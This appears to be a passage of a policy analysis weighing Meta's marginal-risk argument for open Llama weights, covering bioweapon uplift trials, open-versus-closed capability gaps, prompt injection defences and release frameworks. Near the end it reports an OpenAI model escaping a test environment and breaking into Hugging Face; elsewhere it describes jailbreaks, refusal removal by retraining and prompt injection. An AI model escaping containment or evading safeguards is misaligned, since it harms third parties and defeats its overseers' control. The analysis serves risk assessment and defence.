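The novices with models outscored the experts, who had used the internet but no AI, on three of the four tests with expert results. Among these novices, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

One exception was a long virology task in which the researchers gave both groups the scientific paper that contained the main method. The internet group scored 0.58 and the model group 0.53, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, with the paper in hand, participants mainly had to read and understand the method rather than search for it. If they are right, the models helped in the other tasks partly by finding the right information, which Meta thought a search engine could do well enough. The result is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

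Models working alone often outscored novices who used them. In one molecular biology test, the models scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.25 for novices with models. Many participants were evidently not getting the full benefit of the models, so uplift could grow as people get better at using them, even if the models stay the same.

The two 2026 studies are compatible because answering a question about an experiment is easier than carrying it out, and a model can do more of the answering than of the laboratory work. An attacker would need to do both. The computer-based results may be more relevant to someone who has laboratory skills but lacks specialist knowledge, although neither study tested such people.

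### What closed developers concluded

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its main concern was biological weapons. The announcement, quoted by Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, described the step as "precautionary and provisional".

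Anthropic ran controlled trials in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that performance was "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models.

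Meta had run a similar trial with Llama 3 about a year before and found no significant effect. Anthropic attributes the change since the early studies to better models, which probably explains most of it. But Anthropic also gave participants up to two days, compared with Meta's six hours, and its groups had only eight to ten members each, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

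Written plans are also an imperfect guide to what people can do, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its 2024 laboratory pilot found no uplift, but it had only eight participants, and all of them did well on the fairly basic tasks with or without Claude. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a closed system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

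So each company added protections because it could not rule out that its model would enable an attack, without claiming to have proved that it would. Meta had reasoned the other way in 2024, treating the lack of a significant uplift as support for judging the risk low. When an interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, the conclusion can depend on which burden of proof is used. The case for the cautious one is stronger when a developer is about to publish weights, because the developer cannot undo the release if later evidence is alarming.

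Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and have commercial reasons to argue that powerful models need guarding. *Propaganda or Science* objected that Anthropic's earlier warnings rested on data that nobody outside the company could see. This makes it important that Zhang and colleagues, a team from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, also found that models from 2025 gave a large uplift on computer-based work.

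### The models and dates that the comparison covers

| Models | Compared with search alone? | Does the evidence support "adds little"? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Not in the study by Gopal and colleagues | Probably, judging by other chatbots of 2023 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Yes, by Meta | Broadly, though a moderate uplift remains possible |
| Llama 4 (2025) | No trial listed by July 2025 | Unknown |
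| Closed models of mid-2025, laboratory work | Yes | Undecided |
| Closed models of mid-2025, planning and computer tasks | Yes | No |

The entry for Llama 4 relies on the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, which listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for Meta. The list seems to cover only recent models, since it leaves out Meta's work on Llama 3.

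In July 2024, Zuckerberg used web search as the baseline, which was fair for the models Meta was releasing then. His reason, that models learn from information already on the internet, was less sound. Anthropic explains that Claude also learned its biology from scientific papers, books and online discussions. Claude Opus 4 still gave people a clear advantage over the internet in planning, so training on public information does not keep uplift small. Llama 3's uplift was small, as far as anyone could measure, because the model was not yet good enough at using what it had learned. An open model as capable as Claude Opus 4 would presumably give similar help, and its users could remove the refusals.

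The web search baseline has also changed. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both had to keep AI-written summaries out of their control groups' search results. Ordinary users in 2025 had no reason to exclude them, and their search engines already came with a language model, so comparing Llama with search partly meant comparing it with other companies' models.

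## Could attackers already get the same help from other models?

Another model can replace Llama only if an attacker can get access to it and it helps about as much. Meta named closed models, stolen or leaked models, and other open models as substitutes. For most attackers, closed and stolen models are imperfect replacements. Other open models are good replacements only if they are at least as capable as the Llama release. In July 2024, Meta claimed that no other open model matched its newest Llama.

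### Closed models behind an interface

An attacker can ask a hosted chatbot for help, but the developer can see the request. In its 2024 submission to the NTIA, Meta acknowledged that APIs provide "multiple ways to check outputs and vet user behaviors". An attacker who downloads the weights can make requests that nobody else sees, and can train away the model's refusals.

In 2025, however, closed models' safeguards often worked badly, and most of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had no evident trouble with them. An attacker can also split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's closed o3 model refused only 0.7% of the time on a set of hacking exercises. These were practice puzzles, and o3 might have refused more often if asked to break into a named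 hospital. Still, the results support Meta's view that a closed model can give an attacker much of what an open one would.

Privacy matters more when an attack takes many attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. Someone looking for flaws in public code could make that many attempts on a private machine without anyone noticing, while on a hosted model they would give its developer hundreds of chances to spot the pattern.

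Open models can also be cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran several models through simulated attacks on computer networks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the cost of one long run from the developers' advertised prices. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open Chinese model, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. An open model could therefore lead to more attacks even if it is no better than a closed one, because each attempt costs less.

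An attacker who needs a few answers and can find a jailbreak could reasonably use a closed model instead of Llama, but a closed model is a poor substitute if the attacker needs secrecy, hundreds of attempts or a model retrained for the job.

### Stolen and leaked weights

Meta wrote that closed weights "can always end up being in the public domain", whether through theft, leaks or "model extraction attacks". In one kind of extraction attack, someone sends a hosted model many prompts and trains another model to imitate its replies. The imitation may lack some of the original's abilities. The Decoder, for example, suggested that such copying might explain why Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

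Stealing the weights requires either an insider or a way to break into a well-defended company and copy very large files without getting caught. An intelligence service or a few criminal groups might manage it, but a lone extremist or an email scammer almost certainly could not. Zuckerberg's warning about espionage concerned China, the case in which espionage is most plausible.

But a state that steals a model has good reasons not to share it. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft and give the same advantage to the state's rivals. The formula used earlier for leaks had a single probability of escape, but the chance of getting the weights differs from one attacker to another. If a stolen copy is as useful as a published one, then:

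$$\text{marginal risk} = \sum_a (1-q_a)\,(H_{a,\text{published}} - H_{a,\text{hosted}})$$

Here $q_a$ is the chance that attacker $a$ would get the withheld weights anyway, and the $H$ terms now stand for expected harm from that attacker alone. As an invented example, suppose publishing a model would add 10 units of harm through hostile states and 10 through everyone else if neither could get it otherwise. If states have a 50% chance of stealing the model and everyone else has a 5% chance of getting it through a leak, publishing adds 5 units through states and 9.5 through the others, or 14.5 of the original 20. Even a high risk of state theft leaves most of the added harm in place when other attackers would add as much harm as states.

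A company also only needs to keep its weights secret until someone publishes an equally capable model. UK AISI has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, and the most capable models have consistently been closed, with open models some months behind. This lag wouldn't exist if companies' best weights regularly leaked to the public, but it doesn't rule out thefts that states have kept secret.

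### Meta's "first frontier-level" open model

In March 2024, Meta told the NTIA that "equally capable" open models were already generally available. In a July open letter, Zuckerberg called Llama 3.1 405B the "first frontier-level" open source model, meaning the first to rival the best models in existence.

Both statements could be true, because they concern different models. In March Meta's best open model was still Llama 2, and other open models could match it. But the March statement could not justify releasing the 405B model. If that model was the first of its kind, attackers had no equally capable open model before its release.

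Outside measurements broadly fit Meta's claim to be first. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, open models took more than a year to match the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do so. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126, and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model that the French company Mistral released in April 2024, scores 121, although the error ranges overlap.

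Meta could instead have pointed to closed models of similar ability, but these came with monitoring and filters. It could also have relied on its uplift studies, which found no significant advantage over using the internet alone. This is the better defence, because if a model gives an attacker no real help, it doesn't matter whether other models are equally capable. But the safety case then depends on studies that could have missed a moderate effect, and the comparison with other open models adds nothing to it.

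Llama soon lost its lead among open models. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open model that scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 129 for the November version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. If DeepSeek would have released V3 at the same time without Llama, Meta made frontier-level open weights available about five months earlier than they otherwise would have been.

### Llama in Chinese military research

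In November 2024, Meta defended Llama with a comparison to foreign capabilities. Reuters had reported (Taipei Times, 2024) that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's main research body. They designed ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence, and described it in a June 2024 paper.

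Meta's rules prohibited military applications. But RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observed that such a rule is hard to enforce after a release.

Mobile World Live reported that Meta rejected the allegation that its model had military applications. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It also said that the alleged role of one outdated American open model was irrelevant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. This is a marginal-risk argument whose baseline is what China could build for itself.

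Meta's argument probably holds for ChatBIT. On Epoch AI's index, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores 105. Alibaba's Qwen-14B, an open model of similar size released in September 2023, scores 112, and Yi-34B, an open model that the Chinese company 01.AI released two months later, scores 117. By June 2024 the researchers could have used a stronger Chinese model, so not having Llama would have made little difference to them. In Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, said he didn't "see how you can" keep China out of AI at all, because its best scientists work so closely with American ones.

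Meta's reply gives much less support to releasing a new model. Calling Llama 2 outdated only helps explain why its use by the Chinese army did little harm. The same researchers could by then download Llama 3.1 405B, which was not outdated, and no Chinese company had yet published a model of that quality. China's total investment of a trillion dollars doesn't show how soon one would. It also doesn't show whether criminals or terrorists could get the same help elsewhere, since they don't have that money.

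### OpenAI's comparison with existing open models

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave more weight than in the company's earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology, because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene once it had released the weights.

OpenAI tested the model that a determined attacker could make from gpt-oss, not just the one it planned to publish. It assumed the attacker had technical skill and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. OpenAI first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without hurting its general abilities. It then trained one version to solve biology problems with a web browser and another to solve hacking exercises.

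On one set of questions about creating a biological threat, the model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the researchers' estimate of 20% for human experts. If OpenAI had tested only the model it planned to release, it would have learned little about what attackers could do.

The open baselines were three Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. Llama was not among them. The closed baseline was o3. For biology, the researchers used a version that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get through jailbreaks.

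The retrained gpt-oss model did worse than o3 on three of the four main biology tests and one point better on the other. It was generally the most capable of the open models. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It scored below o3 on every hacking test, except that neither could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, but that the marginal risk of releasing it was small.

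The comparison is biased in both directions. The researchers didn't retrain the Chinese models, although an attacker could have, so they probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead over them. But they tested o3 without refusals, which an attacker could match only with a perfect jailbreak, and this makes a closed model look like a better substitute than it is. They also tested what the models could do alone, not how much they helped people. OpenAI was assessing its own product, although the outside tests offer some check.

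Even so, OpenAI scored named alternatives and listed the comparison's weaknesses, whereas Meta in 2024 had mostly asserted that equal models existed. The OpenAI researchers also thought that a small marginal risk was not enough by itself. They warned that a series of open releases could move the frontier to a dangerous level even if each one added little, so developers should also consider absolute risk.

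### How far open models trail in 2026

The leading open models in 2026 are Chinese, and include Z.AI's GLM series, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Several groups have estimated how far such models trail the best closed ones:

| What they measured | Open models behind by |
|---|---|
| General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
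| Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 (UK AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, open models from April and June 2026 (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, published October 2026 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | 6 to 7 months |

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method favors open models, since one can count as having caught up while scoring slightly lower. If an open model has to score higher than the closed one, the gap grows to six months. The true gap may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests, and companies that build closed models don't release all of their best ones.

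UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute considered the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI estimated the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a similar result for Kimi K3,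 which had beaten GLM-5.2 according to The Decoder.

### What a short gap excuses

These open models are a strong defence for any new release that is no better than they are, because withholding it would deny attackers very little. Attackers can already download the existing models, and their safeguards are weak. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

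A frontier model is different, because publishing it gives attackers something they would otherwise have had to wait for. If they would use other open models in the meantime, then roughly:

$$\text{marginal risk} \approx h \times g$$

Here $g$ is the number of months until someone else would publish an equally capable model, and $h$ is the extra harm per month from having this model instead of the best existing open one. $h$ can be large even when $g$ is small. Four months of much better hacking tools could do a great deal of damage, though four months of slightly better scam emails might do little.

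Defenders can use the same months to prepare. UK AISI describes the gap as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Publishing a frontier model on the day it is ready leaves no such window. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Some defenders move much more slowly than a browser developer. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

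The measured gap between closed and open models is also an average of past releases, and the next gap may be longer. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict when, or whether, open models will match them. The estimate also cannot be applied to biology, which it did not cover.

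## Does openness improve scrutiny and defence?

Meta claimed that openness reduces harm because outsiders find faults in open models and help fix them, as they do with open-source software. It also argued that if everyone can use similar models, governments and large institutions can keep smaller attackers in check. The first claim is mainly about accidental harm and the second is about deliberate attacks, so they need separate tests. Outsiders have found real faults in open models, but attackers can keep using the faulty versions. Giving everyone similar models can help against cyber attacks, because defenders can use the same model to repair their systems, but it is a poor defence against biological attacks.

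### The comparison with open-source software

Anyone can read an open-source program's code and suggest corrections for flaws they find. The program's maintainers check these corrections and publish them for users to install. Meta told the NTIA that open source had become the "gold standard in cybersecurity and encryption", and that flaws in closed models could stay hidden for longer because only the developer's own experts look for them.

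Its examples were Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown, four security flaws that it credited the open source community with finding and fixing. Heartbleed and Shellshock were in open-source programs whose code anyone could read, but nobody reported them for years. Spectre and Meltdown were in processors, whose makers keep much of the design secret. The examples are better evidence that many people can work together on a repair than that open code exposes flaws early.

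The comparison is strongest for testing. People can test a downloaded model on their own machines as often as they like, without risking the loss of an account. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack it with the same public tools a real attacker would use, which is more realistic than probing a model from outside.

But weights are much harder to read than code. A programmer can often trace a fault to a particular line, but nobody can look through a model's billions of weights and predict how it will answer a given prompt. So outsiders find many faults by trying prompts, which they can also do with a closed model. Meta acknowledged this in its submission and described a 2023 hacker convention where more than 2,500 people tested Llama 2 alongside models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Large-scale public testing therefore does not require a developer to publish weights.

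Models are also harder to repair than conventional software. A developer can correct a program by changing a few lines, but may have to retrain a model, which can alter its other behaviour. Meta explained that code fixes apply universally, while changes to data or weights often need tailoring or retraining. Outsiders may also be unable to find the cause of a fault because they lack the training data, which Meta withholds partly for privacy reasons.

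Users may also keep running the old version after the developer has corrected it. This happens with ordinary software too, but people running a flawed program usually want the update because the flaw puts them at risk. A person using a model to plan an attack has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Public scrutiny can therefore help a lot with faults that hurt a model's own users, such as biased answers or leaks of private data, but much less with faults that attackers find useful.

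### What outsiders have found

Meta told the NTIA that developers had reported dozens of bugs, improvements and feature requests since the release of Llama 2, and that these led to changes in the next generation. It did not say how many concerned safety, or how many its own staff would have missed. As a more specific example, Meta said that researchers had found ways to trick BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot, into remembering misinformation, and that it had made BlenderBot 3 more resistant.

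Some safety research needs a model's weights. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its replies, which they often can't do through an interface that returns only text. Meta's release of its OPT language model in 2022 helped researchers at the University of Maryland develop watermarking, which puts a hidden statistical pattern into a model's text so that software can recognise it later. This watermarking is most useful for hosted models, though, because anyone running a downloaded copy can leave the pattern out.

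Open weights have also helped researchers attack closed models. Meta's submission cited a study by Andy Zou and others as evidence that the safeguards on hosted models can fail. The researchers used the weights of open models to calculate strings of characters that would overcome refusals, then found that the same strings worked on closed chatbots. They alerted developers to a weakness that might otherwise have been missed, but also showed attackers how to exploit it.

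Testing a model's worst-case harm also requires deep access to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends judging an open model by the harm it could do after someone retrains it for misuse. A developer can run this test before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but outsiders can check the result properly only if they can retrain the model themselves.

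None of this requires every new model to be open. Researchers can develop many methods on models that are already public, so the next release adds less to research than the first one did. It adds more when the newest models behave in ways that older ones don't. Meta quoted a group of experts who complained that researchers had too little access to "large, cutting-edge models", but a developer could also give researchers that access privately.

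Publishing weights also does not guarantee that anyone will scrutinise the model or build defences for it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 unsolved technical problems and finds little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models. It argues that developers need to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

### Meta's defensive tools

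Meta has published tools for people who build products with language models, as part of a project called Purple Llama. Llama Guard is a separate model that checks prompts and replies for harmful content. CyberSecEval is a set of cybersecurity tests, which Meta used to find and reduce risks in one of its coding models before releasing it. Meta later added LlamaFirewall to the project.

LlamaFirewall protects AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page that tells it to send its user's private messages to a stranger. LlamaFirewall uses a small model, PromptGuard 2, to scan for the wording of common attacks, and a larger one, AlignmentCheck, to check whether the agent is still doing what its user asked.

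Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, tested both on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 realistic tasks with attacks built in:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Together, the two tools stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked, but also about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would have completed. A third tool, CodeShield, looks for insecure code written by a model. It was right 96% of the time when it flagged code as insecure, but missed about a fifth of the insecure code.

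These are good results, although Meta's staff tested their own product. They tested mainly one kind of attack and used recordings of earlier runs, so the attackers could not adapt. Because the tool is public, a real attacker can download it and keep rewriting an attack until it gets through.

Meta's security tools do little to reduce deliberate misuse of Llama, because criminals can leave them out. Meta could also have published most of them while keeping Llama closed, because PromptGuard 2 is a small model with its own weights and CodeShield checks code against rules. AlignmentCheck benefits more from Llama's open release, since Meta ran it on Llama models and a company can do the same on its own servers without sending its data elsewhere. Meta contributed to defence by releasing these tools, but they are weak evidence that publishing Llama's weights was safe.

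### Scrutiny that comes too late

The public can examine a model's weights only after the developer publishes them, and by then the developer cannot take them back. If someone discovers a month later that the model is unexpectedly good at planning biological attacks, attackers learn from the discovery which model to use. Most testing of closed models also happens after launch, but their developers can change or withdraw them when users find a fault.

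A developer can answer this objection by releasing a model in stages. It can let outside testers use a hosted version, then let selected researchers study the weights, and publish the weights only if nobody finds a serious danger. Meta told the NTIA that it had worked this way with LLaMA, using researchers' feedback before it moved to a commercial licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar general system, in which more capable models become open if their developers can show that the models are safe, and stay restricted if there is a credible threat of misuse.

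LLaMA also shows how staged release can fail, since its weights soon leaked. A developer can lower that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers run experiments there. But the developer then chooses who gets in, and a few dozen researchers will miss things that thousands of users would notice. A large and varied public is good at finding errors in lesser-known languages or unusual jobs, while a small group of virologists or professional hackers is better placed to judge whether a model can help with a serious attack, which is the judgement a developer most needs before an irreversible release.

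Meta could also reply that public scrutiny of one model makes the next one safer, as it said happened after Llama 2. This works for faults that pass from one generation to the next, but not for a dangerous ability that first appears in the newest model. Staged release is therefore a better answer to the timing objection than a series of full releases, but adopting it means accepting that the most important scrutiny should happen while the model is still closed.

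### Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg relied on scrutiny to deal with what he called "unintentional" harm. For deliberate misuse he made a different argument. TIME quotes him as writing that, if everyone has similar generations of models, "governments and institutions with more compute resources will be able to check bad actors" who have less. The argument seems to run like this:

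1. Open release gives attackers and defenders models of similar quality.
2. When two sides have the same model, the side with more computing power can get more out of it, by running more copies for longer.
3. Governments and large companies have far more computing power than most criminals.
4. They will use it to find and stop attacks.
5. So openness leaves smaller attackers in check.

The argument depends on large institutions being defenders rather than attackers. That is a reasonable assumption when the attackers are scammers or lone extremists, but intelligence services and the hacking groups that work for them also have plenty of computing power, and Meta itself had told the NTIA that many malicious actors were well resourced.

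Zuckerberg also compares openness with a world in which attackers and defenders have models of different quality. If the attackers have the better model, openness clearly helps the defenders. But closed developers can give their best models to defenders first, in which case openness removes the defenders' advantage. Zuckerberg explains how defenders might cope when everyone has the same model, but it is harder to show that they would be better off.

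### Cyber attacks

The argument is strongest for cyber attacks, because attackers and defenders are often looking for the same flaws. A model that finds a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the program's owner, who can then repair it. More computing power lets the owner search more code.

But the owner has to repair the flaw before someone uses it. Suppose a system has $N$ flaws. Attackers find a share $a$ of them, defenders find a share $d$, and defenders repair a share $f$ of the flaws they find before an attack. If the two sides search independently, then:

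$$\text{flaws that attackers can use} = N\,a\,(1 - d f)$$

With 50 flaws and invented values for the rest, the results are:

| Who has the new model | Attackers find | Defenders find | Usable flaws if defenders repair 90% in time | Usable flaws if they repair 50% in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Everyone | 10% | 90% | 0.95 | 2.75 |
| Defenders only | 2% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.55 |

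Giving everyone the model makes little difference if repairs are fast, but if they are slow it triples the number of flaws that attackers can use, even though defenders find nine times as many flaws as attackers. Computing power raises $d$, but $f$ depends more on whether an organisation has the staff to test a repair and whether its users install it. A large technology company may do well on both. A small hospital running old software probably won't, and a government's computing power helps the hospital only if someone passes on the repair and the hospital installs it.

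The formula is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because two sides using the same model will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who searches first therefore removes many of the flaws an attacker would have found. The formula also leaves out defences that don't depend on finding flaws, such as spotting an intruder who is already inside.

In these examples, defenders do best when only they have the model. To arrange that, a developer must be able to tell defenders from attackers, which is difficult.

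### Biological attacks

Computing power matters much less in biology. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus may need only a few good answers from a model, so having fewer computers than a government is not much of a handicap. The laboratory work is a bigger obstacle, and few of the novices Hong and colleagues studied could complete it.

To respond to a new virus, defenders have to detect the outbreak, treat people, and design, test and manufacture a vaccine. They can't do this just by running the attacker's model for longer. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, but American regulators authorised it only in December. Most of that time was spent on trials and production. A better model might shorten the design stage, which was already short, and help somewhat with the rest.

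Software companies can also look for flaws before anyone attacks, and often deliver repairs over the internet, but nobody can immunise people in advance against every virus that someone might make. Governments and companies can take other precautions early, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring waste water for new diseases. These measures would reduce the danger whether or not a developer publishes its weights, and giving everyone the same model doesn't make them much stronger. Zuckerberg's argument would therefore offer little reassurance if an open model gave novices real help with biological weapons.

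### Hugging Face's Chinese defender

In July 2026 an AI system broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how staff used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They first tried leading closed models through APIs. Their requests included real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

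The staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers. The company said that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attack data or stolen credentials left its systems because the model ran in-house. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later technical account in which Hugging Face credited open-weight models, especially GLM-5.2, with helping to decipher most of the intruder's encrypted code. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the closed models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

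This is good evidence for part of Meta's case. A legitimate defender needed help during an emergency, closed models refused, and an open one did the work. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that defenders should not assume their tools will work on real attack material.

Supporters of open models went further. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" and that open source was the fastest way to give defenders the same capabilities as attackers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said there was no reason to restrict American models from tasks that Chinese models readily perform. Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Delangue's business depends on open models and that he had already opposed restricting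 them. Hugging Face was more careful in its own statement, calling the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers.

The case did not test Zuckerberg's argument about large defenders and small attackers. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and had escaped a test environment during an evaluation. The models were closed, and OpenAI had far more computing power than Hugging Face. It is encouraging that Hugging Face held its own against a larger company's technology, but it had to analyse an attack that was already over or nearly so. It had also detected the intrusion through AI-assisted monitoring, but did not specify in its statement which model the monitoring used.

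One case also can't show how often closed models lock defenders out, or how often attackers benefit from open models that have no working filters. Open models help both groups because the developer can't control how they are used, so counting only the defenders who benefit is misleading. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them, but that would not help a team that needs to keep its data in-house.

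The case supports having at least one capable open model more than it supports releasing another. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 once it was available, whether or not Meta published anything. A new open model would have helped only if it did the work better, more cheaply or with fewer worries about its origin.

### Weighing benefits against added risk

Meta asks the government to weigh benefits against marginal risks. This seems right in principle, since banning anything that adds some risk would rule out most useful technology. But marginal risk already accounts for the attacks that defenders prevent with a released model, so listing their prevention as a benefit counts it twice.

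Other benefits, such as cheaper software or faster medical research, are separate and require a judgement about how much harm they are worth. The people who gain may not be the people who would suffer from an attack. Society may also not want to accept a small chance of an enormous loss, which an average can obscure, in return for many modest gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. It does not extend that judgement to dangerous models.

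Meta also gave little evidence of how much Llama contributed. In its 2024 submission, Meta reported that over 800 groups had applied for grants to use Llama 2 for social purposes, and it cited forecasts that AI would add trillions of dollars to the world economy. The number of applications shows that groups wanted to use Llama, but not how much worse they would have done with another model. The economic forecasts cover AI in general, which would include closed models.

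Meta's submission does not estimate how many attacks open release prevents or how many serious faults only outsiders found. The LlamaFirewall tests measure only how well the tool works once installed. To measure the benefit of scrutiny, Meta could have recorded which faults outsiders reported, how many of them its own testers had missed, how long each repair took and how many users moved to the repaired version. Meta kept track of the reports themselves, but its submission included none of these figures.

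## How did Meta write the comparison into its release rules?

On 3 February 2025 Meta wrote its marginal-risk argument into company rules with its Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1). The framework set out when Meta would release, withhold or stop developing a model, and several of its tests compared the model with tools that attackers already had. In April 2026 Meta replaced it with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework (version 2). The new rules exclude other AI models from some of these comparisons but not all, so Meta might now have to keep a model closed that it could have published under version 1.1.

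Meta had agreed in May 2024 to write such rules, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American group that wanted binding safety tests, called it a "refreshing concession" for Meta to admit that some models may be too dangerous to release, but the group was less happy with the wording.

### From a catastrophe to a risk level

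In version 1.1, Meta (2025) started by listing six catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how an attacker might use a model to help cause it. One of the outcomes is widespread economic damage from fraud. In its threat scenario, a model runs entire scams, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, "for significantly less than the cost of services on the black market".

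An outcome had to meet four criteria to count. Meta had to be able to describe a plausible path to it and simulate at least part of that path. The outcome had to be catastrophic. Its effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. And it had to be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not already cause it with "existing tools and resources", on the same scale and at the same cost. This last criterion is the marginal-risk argument in its simplest form.

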